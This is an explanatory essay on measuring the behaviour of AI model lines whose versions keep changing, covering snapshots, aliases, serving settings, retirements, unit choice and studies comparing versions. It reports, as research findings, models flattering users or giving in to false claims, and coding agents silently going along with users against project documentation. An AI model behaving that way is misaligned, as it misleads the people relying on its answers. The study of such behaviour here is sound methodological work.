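# Measuring the behaviour of an AI model line whose versions keep changing

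## What does the name of a model line refer to?

People usually describe the behaviour of AI systems by brand. For example, they say "ChatGPT is sycophantic", meaning that OpenAI's chatbot tends to flatter its users or to agree with them when they are wrong. They make similar claims about Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen. Each of these products runs on a large language model, a program that writes text piece by piece and whose behaviour depends mainly on its weights, the billions of numbers that developers set by training. Developers replace these models every few months but keep the brand name.

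That leaves the claim about ChatGPT badly underspecified. OpenAI has run the chatbot on a long series of models, with larger and smaller ones in use at the same time, so anyone checking the claim must first ask which model it refers to, and when. The answer also depends on the settings, such as the hidden instructions that precede a conversation, and on the prompts. A model may give in when a user disputes the release year of a film but not when the user disputes the dose of a drug. A testable version of the claim would be something like "on 3 October this model, at its default settings, gave in to the user in 22% of its replies to these 500 prompts". People rarely make claims that specific, and for many purposes few would want to know something so narrow.

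### Lines, tiers and versions

A model line is a named series of models from one developer, such as Claude. A version is one released model with its own fixed weights, such as Claude Opus 5.5. Most lines also have tiers, which are size or price classes. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* listed four current Claude tiers: Fable, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. Prices ran from $8 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) for Fable 5.2 to as little as 10 cents for Haiku 5.5.

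Developers don't use these words consistently. *Models overview* calls the whole of Claude a family, but in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) the "Claude 5.5 family" is a single generation that spans the tiers. Anthropic's API, the interface other software uses to send requests to the models, has a field called "line" that returns "opus" for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which is a tier in the sense above. The tiers also change. Fable dates only from June 2026, and according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup for programmers, Google dropped its Pro and Flash labels with Gemini 4 and now sells Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon.

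A programmer who needs one particular version asks for a snapshot, an identifier under which the provider promises to serve the same model every time. Anthropic's older snapshots carry a date, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. An alias is a name that the provider can redirect to a different version. For example, the undated claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for the newest dated snapshot of Sonnet 4.5. The name claude-sonnet-4-6 has the same undated format, but it is a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that the company dropped the dates with its 4.6 generation but still promises to serve the same model under each of these identifiers.

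Serving settings are everything around the weights that affects an answer: the system prompt (standing instructions ahead of the user's message), the sampling of words, the reasoning mode, safety filters, and any agent software that lets the model use tools. They can differ between two people who use the same version on the same day. For example, Sonnet 5.5 has an adjustable effort setting. Help Net Security's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 gets faster without a price hike* (2026) lists the default as Medium in Anthropic's apps and High on the platform for developers. So by default, a researcher testing through the platform uses a different effort setting from a member of the public using the app.

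Names and weights don't match one to one either. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different levels of safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), and only approved organisations can use Mythos. Requests sent to one name can also go to different models. Anthropic routes certain cybersecurity requests for Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 4.8, and some biology requests to Opus 5, as Digital Trends reported in *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.1 level performance*. Higher-risk cybersecurity tasks for Sonnet 5.5 fall back to Sonnet 5. An auditor who asked Opus 5.5 a few hundred questions about hacking and counted the refusals could be partly measuring Opus 4.8.

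For ordinary users the bare name is vaguer still. Sonnet 5 became the default on the Free and Pro plans at its launch, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026). A few weeks later Opus 5 became the default on the more expensive Max plan, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. Two people comparing what "Claude" had told them that summer might have been on different plans and using different versions.

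### How the model behind a name changes

The most visible change is the release of a successor. Sonnet 5.5 followed Sonnet 5 on 28 September 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reports that it scored 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of multi-step work in a command-line interface, against 10.3% for Sonnet 5. A successor can differ in behaviour as well as ability. Help Net Security quotes David Loker of CodeRabbit, an early customer, who found that Sonnet 5.5 no longer had Sonnet 5's tendency to search the web too often. This is one customer's impression, and the impressions that circulate at a launch are usually favourable. If he is right, though, "Sonnet searches the web too much" was a fair description only until Sonnet 5.5 came out.

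A provider can also change which model version an alias refers to. Anthropic's 2025 documentation offered names such as claude-3-7-sonnet-latest, and Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* describes how aliases automatically refer to the most recent snapshot of a given model. Anthropic released two snapshots of Claude Sonnet 3.5, dated June and October 2024. A program that always requested the newest Sonnet 3.5 would have switched from the first to the second without any change to its code or the model name in it. Someone who logged only the alias could not tell afterwards which snapshot had produced a given answer.

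Finally, the settings can change while the weights stay the same. Anthropic guarantees fixed weights for each identifier, but according to *Model IDs and versioning*, the guarantee doesn't cover the surrounding infrastructure, including the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic. Updates to this infrastructure occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour, and Anthropic names them as the most likely cause when a stable identifier starts to behave unexpectedly. All of this rests on the provider's account, and how an outsider could establish that anything has changed is a separate problem.

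In the consumer apps, the software around the model changes even faster. Anthropic's *Release notes* for the Claude apps have entries on seven days in November 2026. Most of the changes, such as a new look for the mobile app, should hardly affect the answer to a plain question. Others let the model operate a user's desktop or exchange files with connected apps, which could well affect a study of how it uses tools. Anthropic switches on several of these features gradually, so knowing the date isn't enough to tell which software a given user had.

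### The pace of replacement

Between June and November 2026 Anthropic released eight new versions of Claude, if each pair of Fable and Mythos counts as one. (A statement that NDTV Profit quotes in *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as "the same underlying model".)

| Release in 2026 | Version | Days since the previous version in its tier |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 | first in its tier |
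| 30 June | Sonnet 5 | 133 |
| 24 July | Opus 5 | 57 |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | 84 |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 | 60 |
| 28 September | Sonnet 5.5 | 90 |
| 7 October | Haiku 5.5 | 357 |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | 69 |

Most of these dates come from Anthropic's own pages, including *Announcements* for Fable 5.2. The exact days for Fable 5.1, Haiku 5.5 and some of the predecessors are inferred from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which lists the earliest date each model may be retired. Wherever both dates are known, the earliest retirement date is one year after release, as it is for Fable 5 (Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*).

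A new version of Claude arrived about every three weeks on average, but the pace varied widely between tiers. A study of Haiku 4.5 described the current Haiku for almost a year, while a study of Opus 5 described the current Opus for two months. Other vendors also release models often. TecAdmin, which took its dates from the vendors, lists three Gemini 4 models from Google between 10 and 18 November, Qwen4-Max from Alibaba on 16 November, and two GPT-6.2 models from OpenAI on 17 November.

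A superseded version remains available for some time. Anthropic launched Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, according to *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025). Almost exactly a year later, it announced that the model would be retired on 22 January 2027, about fourteen months after launch. Five newer versions of Opus came out in that time. At the start of December 2026, *Model deprecations* listed sixteen active identifiers, or thirteen versions once the Fable and Mythos pairs are merged. At any given moment, "Claude" therefore refers to a dozen or so models, some used much more heavily than others, and the set changes from month to month.

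### A rate for a version and a figure for a line

The behaviour rate of a single version v, written b_v, measures the share of its responses that show a defined behaviour on a stated set of prompts, under stated serving settings. For example, if the behaviour is giving in to a user who wrongly objects, and the version does so in 150 of 1,000 replies, the estimate of b_v is 0.15.

One reply per prompt is a poor basis for such an estimate. At each step the model computes probabilities for the next token and the software draws one token at random according to them, so the same prompt can produce a flattering reply one time and a blunt one the next. Suppose the true rate on some prompt is 30%. With ten replies, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is about 14 percentage points, so results of 10% or 50% would not be unusual. With a thousand replies, it is about 1.4 points.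 Rare behaviour requires even more replies to detect. If one reply in a hundred is harmful, a tester who draws twenty replies will see no harm about four times in five. Without repeated sampling, a tester can't tell whether two versions differ or their replies differed by chance. A good test also needs many prompts, because drawing more replies to the same few prompts doesn't make those prompts representative.

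Researchers have often reduced this noise by setting the temperature, the parameter that controls how random the draw is, to zero. *Exploring the Responses of Large Language Models to Beginner Programmers' Help Requests* (Hellas, Koutcheme and colleagues, 2023) did this. It is no longer possible on the newest Claude versions, because the API version of 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets a temperature, and earlier API versions already reject non-default values for Claude 4.7 and later models. Zero temperature was only a partial remedy anyway, because it yields something close to the model's single most probable wording. If a prompt gets flattery in 40% of replies at the ordinary settings people use, it may get flattery every time or never at zero temperature.

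A line-level figure combines the rates of several versions:

B = Σ w_v b_v, where the weights w_v add up to 1.

The weights w_v are shares in an average, not the weights inside a model. If a line has an older version that flatters in 10% of replies and a newer one that flatters in 30%, equal weights make B 20%. If the weights follow use, B is 14% while four-fifths of the traffic goes to the older version, and 26% once four-fifths goes to the newer one. The line then looks nearly twice as sycophantic as before, although neither model has changed, which statisticians call a composition effect. Which weights to choose depends on the question someone wants to answer with B, and the statement "ChatGPT is sycophantic" doesn't specify them.

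### Who wants statements about lines

A company that builds a product on Claude will have to use several versions over the product's life, because Anthropic retires old models. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and it recommends a replacement. For Sonnet 4, which retired in June 2026, the recommended replacement is now Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic also advises customers to test their applications on the new model well before the old one is retired. These customers would most like to know how much of their experience with the old version carries over to the new one.

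Regulators have a similar interest, because they deal with companies, and a version may well be replaced before an inquiry into it ends. Users mostly don't pick a version. They want to know whether to trust whatever is called Claude or ChatGPT, both now and next month.

The model that researchers tested may be gone, or at least out of date, by the time anyone reads their paper. Hellas and colleagues took 150 requests for help from an online programming course and had two OpenAI models, Codex and the newer GPT-3.5, explain what was wrong with the students' code. They did the analysis in March 2023. On 21 March OpenAI announced that it would end support for the Codex API within days, which made the Codex half of the results, in the researchers' words, "nearly impossible to replicate". GPT-4 had come out the week before, and the paper appeared at a conference in August.

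*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) warns that providers may still retire or update models without notice, and asks researchers who use language models to judge search results to keep re-validating those models. Anthropic counts researchers' loss of access among the downsides of retiring models. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again at some point, which would help with replication.

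Most readers of a paper about a retired model want to know about its successors. Hellas and colleagues addressed this once they had access to GPT-4, reporting that it did somewhat better than GPT-3.5 but did not fully remove the problems they had found. They called the observation anecdotal.

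## Which unit should be measured?

Anyone who wants to measure how Claude behaves has to decide which replies to collect and what the resulting rate should describe. Researchers often test one thing and draw conclusions about another, for example by testing a single snapshot and writing about the whole line. That can be reasonable, but it takes an extra assumption, which is easier to spot once the unit is explicit. The main candidates are these:

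| Unit | Question it answers | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | What happened to this user? | Whether the replies were typical |
| Snapshot | How does this version behave under stated settings? | How its successor will behave |
| Alias | What does software get when it requests this name? | Any switch to another version |
| Tier | What do customers get in this price class? | Differences between generations |
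| Line | Can people trust whatever carries this brand? | Differences between tiers and versions |
| Developer | How do one company's models turn out? | Differences between its lines and products |
| Product with its agent software | What will this tool do on a user's computer? | Whether the model or the software is responsible |
| Trained character | Do several versions share a manner or a set of values? | Differences in ability |

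A single conversation is the right unit after an incident. If a chatbot told a patient to double a dose, the transcript shows what it said, and a low average error rate doesn't change that. But a transcript shows almost nothing about how often the same thing happens to other people, and the conversations people share online tend to be unusual.

For most research, the snapshot is the best unit to collect data on, provided the researcher also records the serving settings. Researchers can later average the rates for individual snapshots by tier, line or developer, but they can't recover those rates from a single rate for "Claude" if the logs don't identify the snapshots.

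Snapshots don't last long, though. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) reports 22 model retirements at three providers, with a median of about 16 months between release and retirement. The end date can also depend on the host. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Haiku 3.5 disappeared from Anthropic's own services on 19 February 2026, but Google Cloud had later shutdown dates for both. Researchers who want others to check their results should therefore record the host as well as the identifier.

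The developer makes sense as a unit when the question is about a company's training methods or its responsibility. There is some evidence that companies influence how their models behave. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) found that certain habits of replying to pushy users group by company and not by release date. But a rate for OpenAI, for example, would combine the models in ChatGPT with GPT-OSS, a pair of models that anyone can download, even though few people use the two in the same way.

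The trained character is the most speculative unit in the table. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* offers a theory of where this character comes from. A model first learns to predict text, and doing this well requires simulating the people and fictional characters who appear in the text. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which answers users. Anthropic distinguishes this persona from the AI system that produces it. If the theory is right, one could ask whether Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 are two systems producing the same character, as two actors can both play Hamlet.

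Anthropic's theory doesn't imply that they are. The company is confident that the theory captures an important part of how assistants behave, but less sure how complete it is or whether it will hold as the later phase of training grows. Nobody can sample replies from a character directly, so a researcher has to test the versions one by one and see what they have in common. Two versions could also share a character while one makes far more mistakes.

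### The model and its software

A coding agent combines a model with a harness, the software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. Parikh tested fourteen agents. Each received a small software project and a one-line instruction, and a hidden check recorded what it did. In some scenarios the user insisted on something the project's documentation contradicted, and Parikh counted how often the agent went along without mentioning the contradiction.

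Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in three of six replies when it ran in Gemini CLI, Google's harness, and in six of six when it ran in OpenCode, a harness that can run models from many companies. Parikh concludes that the harness is part of the behaviour.

That is plausible, but six replies per harness are very few. If the harness made no difference and three of the twelve replies mentioned the contradiction, all three would come from the same harness about 18% of the time. The replies are also not independent, because they come from only two scenarios, each run three times per harness. The result is a good reason to run a larger test, but it is weak evidence for a claim about Gemini CLI.

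Some of the differences between models were larger. Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, never went along silently in OpenCode. OpenAI's coding product Codex always did. But comparing Codex with Opus 5 in OpenCode changes both the model and the harness, so a tester couldn't tell which mattered. To separate their effects, the tester has to run one model in several harnesses and several models in one harness.

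Whether it is worth separating the model from the harness depends on who is asking. A programmer who uses Gemini CLI every day needs the rate for that product and may not care which of the two causes the behaviour. Google would need to know, because fixing the harness is a different job from retraining the model.

### Which models belong together?

Measuring the larger units also requires deciding which models belong to them. The simplest rule is to group models that share a name. Anyone can apply it, but it makes membership depend on the company's marketing. When Google dropped the labels Pro and Flash with Gemini 4, both tiers ended under this rule, regardless of how much the models had changed.

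Defining a lineage by descent of weights is closer to what the word means in biology. One model descends from another if its developer began training it from the other's weights. This gives some reason to expect similar behaviour, because the later model starts out as a copy of the earlier one. Developers of closed models seldom publish which weights they started from, so outsiders mostly can't apply the rule.

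A model line can also be defined by developer, which is easy to check, or by market role. Two models have the same market role if customers use them for the same purpose, such as serving as the default on a free plan, or if a provider recommends one as the replacement for the other. Market role probably matters most to a company whose model is about to be retired.

These rules often agree. Opus 5.5 has the same name, developer and role as Opus 5, and may well descend from it. The rules disagree about Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which differ only in their safeguards. They are one model by descent but two by name and market role.

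It seems best to choose the unit according to the behaviour being measured. The safeguards are meant to change how the model handles dangerous requests, so a tester who measures refusals of hacking questions should keep Fable and Mythos separate. Flattery in everyday conversation might be almost the same in both, and a short test of each could confirm that before anyone treats them as one unit.

The rules also give different results when someone downloads an open model such as Meta's Llama, trains it further and publishes the result. The new model descends from Llama but has a different name and developer, and perhaps a different use. A study of "Llama" should include it if the study covers models built from Meta's weights, but not if it covers only Meta's releases.

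### Siblings and successors

Two models that share a name can also be different sizes of the same release rather than successive versions, and the two relationships are easy to confuse. Ku and Siddiqui reanalysed an experiment in which four models each decided whether to approve or decline the same fifty cases. The models ran on Groq, a company that hosts open models. Each model answered each case three times at temperature zero, and its most frequent answer counted as its decision.

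Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, which have 8 and 70 billion weights, reached opposite decisions in 26 of the 50 cases. GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-OSS 120B did so in 15 of 50. Randomness in the replies explains very little of these disagreements, because repeating a question rarely changed a model's answer. In each family, this happened for 2 of the 100 combinations of model and case.

Siddiqui originally presented both pairs as predecessors and successors, but later corrected the label. OpenAI released the two GPT-OSS models together on 5 August 2025, as a smaller and a larger option, so neither replaced the other. The two Llama models belong to the same family, but Ku and Siddiqui found no provider that had named the 70B model as the successor to the 8B one. Groq recommended replacing Llama 3.1 8B with GPT-OSS 20B, and Llama 3.3 70B with GPT-OSS 120B or a Qwen model.

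The comparison shows that choosing between two sizes of GPT-OSS can reverse 30% of a customer's decisions, and the customer makes that choice deliberately. If the models were labelled as successive versions, a bank or an insurer might conclude that a routine update can reverse that many of its decisions. Because the larger model approved fewer cases, anyone who took it for the newer one would also think the line was becoming stricter over time.

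The 52% for Llama is also less informative than it looks, because Llama 3.1 8B approved 49 of the 50 cases. Any model that approved about half of them would have contradicted it about half the time, so Ku and Siddiqui treat this pair as a boundary case.

They also used the existing answers to compare each Llama model with the replacement that Groq recommended. Decisions changed in 19 of 50 cases between Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B, and in 32 between Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B. All 32 changed from approval to refusal, though Llama 3.1 8B had approved nearly everything. They planned neither comparison in advance. Some of the changes may come from the settings, because the Llama models could write at most 120 tokens, while the GPT-OSS models could write up to 900 and had a reasoning setting that the Llama runs lacked.

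Decisions changed in 38% of cases for the larger pair, which came from different companies, and in 30% for the two GPT-OSS models, which differ in size. With only fifty cases, the 95% confidence intervals run from 26% to 52% and from 19% to 44%, so there is too little data to tell whether switching companies changes more decisions than switching sizes within a family. Ku and Siddiqui conclude only that nobody should presume a replacement is equivalent.

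### Redrawing the boundary

Geographers have long had a similar problem. They often have figures for districts rather than individual people, and their results depend on how the districts are drawn. Gehlke and Biehl recognised this in 1934, and it later became known as the modifiable areal unit problem. One part of the problem is scale. Merging small areas into larger ones generally strengthens the correlations between their averages. The other part is zoning, where the number of areas stays the same but the borders move. Politicians exploit this when they redraw constituencies so that the same votes elect a different party.

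The set of models that counts as a model line can also change. Suppose that Fable refuses 60% of hacking questions, Mythos refuses 10%, and three other Claude models refuse 30% each. The equal-weight average over all five is 32%. If Mythos doesn't count as a separate member because it has the same weights as Fable, the average rises to 37.5%. If someone keeps Mythos and drops Fable, it falls to 25%. Each of these choices is defensible, and the average changes even though the models stay the same.

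The same thing happens in real data from Ku and Siddiqui, where Llama 3.1 8B approved 98% of the cases, Llama 3.3 70B 46%, GPT-OSS 20B 34% and GPT-OSS 120B 12%. Grouping the models by name gives averages of 72% for Llama and 23% for GPT-OSS, which suggests that OpenAI's models are stricter than Meta's. Grouping them by market role, following Groq's advice, gives 66% for the two smaller models and 29% for the two larger ones, which suggests instead that larger models are stricter. Merging all four gives 47.5%, which is close to the rate of Llama 3.3 70B but far from the other three.

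Boundaries can also shift during a time series. Someone measuring Claude's top tier would have switched from Opus to Fable in June 2026, when Anthropic introduced Fable. Any jump in the results that month could come from switching models alone, and someone who kept measuring Opus wouldn't see it.

Geographers recommend repeating an analysis with several sets of boundaries to see whether the result holds. Model testers can do the same with different groupings of versions. It helps to choose the rule for grouping versions before looking at the results, so that testers aren't tempted to pick the grouping with the most striking result. Many geographers may have only the totals that a census office publishes for each area, but model testers usually have separate results for each version and can publish them so that readers can try other groupings.

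### Asking the models

Another idea is to use a model's own answers to determine its boundaries. In two experiments, one group of researchers used a system prompt to give the model a description of what it was. They then showed it several alternative descriptions in random order and asked it to rate switching to each.

The first experiment tested whether the ratings depended on content. Fifteen models from six companies rated descriptions on a scale from −2 to +2. A description of the model as its trained weights averaged +0.59, and the same description in completely different words averaged +0.58. A version with contradictions built in scored −1.72. So the models weren't just reacting to style, and they didn't accept every description they were given.

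The second experiment offered 13 of these models six ways to draw the boundary: the instance (this conversation), the weights, the collective (all copies running at the same time), the lineage (the model family across versions), the character, and the scaffolded system (the model with its memory, tools and social context). The descriptions were similar in length and style. The control was a minimal prompt that gave only the model's name and called it an AI assistant.

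With the minimal prompt, 11 of the 13 models rated character highest, and its average across all 13 was 4.1 out of 5. Ratings of the other options varied more. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave lineage 4.4 and weights only 2.6, while GPT-5.2 rated lineage well below the average of the other models. Claude Opus 3 and Opus 4 rated lineage higher than later Claude models did.

However, these preferences shifted with the prompt. When the researchers assigned one of the six boundaries at the start, the models picked that boundary as their favourite in 75% to 96% of trials, depending on the boundary. A tester who relied on these answers would get a different unit after changing a paragraph of the system prompt.

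Even a model's belief about which line it belongs to is easy to change. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) describes experiments in which GPT and Gemini models were given the wrong identity in a system prompt. Their preferences typically shifted towards the model they were told they were, most readily when that was Claude. A model's answer to "which model are you?" is therefore poor evidence of what is running, though the shift doesn't mean that the models behaved like Claude in other ways.

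Developers also train their models in how to talk about themselves, so a model's preference for one boundary may simply reflect that training. Even a stable, sincere preference for lineage wouldn't show that the versions in the lineage behave alike, or help a regulator who needs to know which product gave someone bad advice.

The ratings are still worth collecting as a behaviour in their own right. A model that identifies with its lineage might react differently to news of its replacement than one that identifies with its weights. It would be interesting to test this, and each version would have to be tested separately because the Claude models' ratings already differ.

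### When a changed model counts as new

Lawmakers also have to decide what counts as one model, because companies' duties depend on it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces as *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers only the most advanced models. The chapter defines "model" broadly, so one model can include versions with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards.

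By that definition, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 would be two versions of the same model. When a company assesses risk, the code requires it to consider all the versions that together create the risk, including advanced versions with few or no safeguards and versions in wide use, so it can't assess only its best-protected version. When the company compares different models, though, "model" means a single version. Using different units for different questions seems sensible.

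The code's test for a changed model is whether the change undermines the company's earlier case that the risks were acceptable. It doesn't set a point at which the model becomes a new one. A company may have to update its report after further training, after giving the model more tools or more computation per answer, or after a material change in how the model is built into other software. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before the changed model goes on the market. It must also update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when nothing relevant has changed.

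California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, relies more on the distinction between old and new. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. It therefore matters which earlier weights a model was built from, and further training can take a model over the threshold. The Act doesn't define "substantially modified", so the developer is the first to judge whether a version qualifies.

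## Do versions of the same line behave alike?

Someone who found Opus 5 blunt may expect Opus 5.5 to be blunt too. The shared name justifies that expectation only if two versions of Claude are closer in bluntness than a version of Claude and a version of Gemini usually are. Similarity between the two versions isn't enough, because most chatbots resemble each other in many ways.

Statisticians measure this kind of resemblance with the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It splits the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) into a part between lines and a part between versions of the same line:

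ICC = variance between lines / (variance between lines + variance within lines)

Suppose three versions of one line flatter users in 10%, 12% and 14% of replies, and three versions of another line do so in 30%, 32% and 34%. The ICC, which is the share of variance that lies between lines, is 0.98, and anyone who knows the line can guess a version's rate to within a few points. If both lines had versions at 10%, 20% and 30%, the ICC would be 0, and knowing the line would not help predict a version's rate. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) uses the same statistic to check how consistently models play an assigned persona, and treats values below 0.2 as a sign that the variation is mostly noise.

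The rates have to be fairly precise for this to work. Suppose the standard deviation is 5 percentage points between lines and 3 between versions of the same line. The ICC is then 25 / (25 + 9), or 0.74. If the rates are around 20% and a tester estimates each one from only 100 replies, each estimate has a standard error of 4 points. This raises the apparent variance within lines to 9 + 16 = 25 and lowers the estimated ICC to 0.50, although the models are the same.

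The ICC also depends on which models are in the comparison. It falls when rival companies' models become more alike, even if every line is as consistent as before. On some behaviours, models differ little whatever their line. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to pick a word, and 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

### Models that answer alike

Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, gave 32 models from six lines the same 10,000 prompts from 13 public benchmarks. They ran each answer through an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers (here 4,096) so that similar texts get similar lists. To compare two models, they measured the distance between the lists for their answers to each prompt and averaged it over all prompts.

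By this measure, 21 of the 32 models had their nearest neighbour in their own line. If neighbours were random, about five would. Three other embedding models gave similar counts, between 19 and 22.

The researchers also used a second measure, the Gromov-Wasserstein discrepancy, which ignores which answer belongs to which prompt. It uses the distances among each model's own answers, which show, for example, whether they form a few tight clusters or spread out evenly. It then finds the pairing of the two models' answers that makes these distances match most closely. The measure therefore compares how the answers are arranged relative to one another, regardless of where each set is located.

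On this second measure, only 14 of the 32 models had their nearest neighbour in their own line. Gemini 3.1 Pro's nearest neighbour was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, and one Claude Opus model's was GPT-5.2. So versions of a line seem to resemble each other more in what they write in reply to a given prompt than in how each model's answers relate to one another. But the second measure used only 256 of the prompts, so it may also be noisier.

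Both results are well above chance, but they don't show how large the differences between lines are. A model's nearest neighbour can be in its own line even if all 32 models are nearly the same distance apart. The prompts were mostly exam-style questions, so the map provides little evidence about flattery or manipulation. Newer models also tended to be closer to models from other lines, so lines seem to be getting less distinct.

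Some lines are more uniform than others. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared the words that models used to explain their answers to statistics exam questions. Similarity averaged 0.509 for pairs of models from the same company, slightly more than the 0.481 for pairs from different companies. Anthropic's three models averaged 0.614, but xAI's models averaged 0.414, which is below the average for pairs from different companies.

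### Sixteen models on the same cases

Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026), in *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, used a task with no single correct answer. Sixteen models each wrote clinical readings, in Spanish, of fifteen invented psychotherapy cases, thirty times per case. The researchers measured each text's average distance from the other models' texts on the same case in the same run. A higher average distance means that a model's texts differ more from those of the other models.

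The spread of these distances was 0.0069 within lines and 0.0146 between lines, a ratio of 0.469. A low ratio indicates that versions of the same line resemble each other, unlike a low ICC, which indicates the opposite. The narrow interval around the ratio, from 0.435 to 0.502, reflects only the variation between runs. Only five lines had two members, so a sixth could easily move the ratio outside that interval.

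Four of the five pairs also differed in model size, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only the Gemini pair compared two generations. Those two models differed by 0.0067, less than half the spread between lines, which fits the idea that a line behaves similarly across generations. Before the researchers removed failed outputs, such as error fragments and endless repetition, the two had looked as far apart as models from different lines. Anyone comparing versions should check for such failures first, because a faulty connection to one version can look like a change in its behaviour.

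Two models can also be equally far from the group without resembling each other, since they may differ from it in opposite ways. The differences were small. By the researchers' measure of variety, the sixteen models together produced the equivalent of 1.69 distinct texts per case, compared with 1.43 for a single model answering sixteen times.

### Whether a model gives in, and how

Parikh (2026), in *Conduct Under Pressure*, found that whether versions of the same line behave alike can depend on which behaviour is measured, even within one set of conversations. The study put 60 models from 13 companies through scripted conversations in which the user keeps pushing, for example by insisting that 5 × 9 is 54 or begging for a doctor's note for a sick day they didn't take. Six language models then labelled each conversation for whether the model held its position or gave in, and for whether it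 did any of 17 things along the way, such as naming the user's feelings or citing its own rules.

Parikh then calculated how much of the variance between models was due to which company made them. For six of the 17 habits, the share was between 0.43 and 0.59. Randomly shuffled company labels give an average share of 0.16, because small groups differ by chance. Anthropic's models held their position while naming the user's feelings in 77% of conversations, compared with 41% for the average model and 28% for OpenAI's. Google's models held their position while citing their own rules or their nature as an AI in 37% of conversations, about three times the average.

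For folding itself, the company's share was only 0.27, and it fell to 0.19 after Parikh adjusted for release date. Newer models folded less (the correlation between release date and folding rate was −0.67). So in these first scenes, the company name was a poor guide to whether a model resisted, although it was a fairly good guide to the way a model resisted.

A second set of six scenes partly confirmed this, as four of the six habits again differed by company. For one of the four, offering the user an alternative, the difference disappeared when Parikh counted only the conversations in which the model held. Companies whose models hold more often have more chances to show this habit.

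But in the new scenes, whether a model folded also depended on which company made it. Anthropic's models folded in 7% of conversations, OpenAI's in 38% and Meta's in 58%. Much of this difference came from one scene, in which a nursing student wants to drop out in her last semester to run an Etsy shop and asks the model to be happy for her. All the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models warned her twice and then apologised for the warnings. Parikh counts this as folding, although nothing they said was false and many people might do the same. Without that scene, the share attributed to company fell from 0.44 to 0.30.

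Claude models from the 4.5 generation onwards had held in every conversation until Opus 5.5, which folded in both runs of the new nursing scene and in one run of another new scene. Three conversations are too few to say that Claude has become more pliable, but they show that a new version can fold even when the versions just before it did not.

Another of Parikh's studies found a larger change within lines. It asked 45 models to judge a choice between two reasonable options, such as two names for a cat, once neutrally and once with "right?" at the end. Adding "right?" made the early Claude models agree more often, by up to 7 percentage points, and later ones less often, by up to 32. The effect also reversed in the GPT and Qwen lines. Claude's range of 39 points is more than half the range across all 45 models, so a single figure for how Claude responds to such questions would describe few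 of its versions.

### Scores that don't carry over

An organisation that has tested one version for truthfulness or bias may want to reuse the score when the next version comes out. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, checked whether that is reliable for four open model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). They ran five tests of truthfulness, social bias and safety on three successive versions of each line. Each test had 200 questions, each in three wordings.

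Scores changed by an average of 8.00 percentage points from one version to the next, whether up or down. Nineteen of the 40 changes (47.5%) were regressions, where the newer version scored lower. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 42.5% to 51.3% and then fell to 24.7%. Mistral's scores on the same test were much more stable, at 50.8%, 51.2% and 50.0%.

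Scores would move somewhat by chance even if nothing had changed between versions. To estimate how much, the researchers pooled the results of a line's three versions into one success rate for each combination of test and wording. They then simulated scores 5,000 times as if all three versions had that rate. The simulated scores moved by 2.22 points per step on average, and the observed changes were 3.6 times as large.

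This simulation treats all the answers as independent, which they aren't. Every version answered the same questions, which makes the real noise smaller than the simulation assumes. A model also tends to answer three wordings of a question in the same way, which makes the noise larger. Fan and colleagues therefore describe the ratio as a measure of size and not as a significance test. I still expect the conclusion to hold in a better simulation, because even if the extra wordings added no information, chance would produce a change of slightly less than 4 points, half of what they found.

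The choice of models and tests is a bigger limitation. None of the models had more than 12 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial models probably have, and the researchers ran them in a compressed form. Four of the five tests weren't in their standard format. One wording asked the model to reason before answering, but the model could write only 64 tokens, so cutting the reasoning short may have caused some wrong answers. Such problems might partly explain a fall like Qwen's on TruthfulQA.

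Not every step was a new generation either, since Yi-1.5 6B and Yi-1.5 9B were two sizes of one release. But the average is 7.68 points without the steps that changed size, so size doesn't explain the result.

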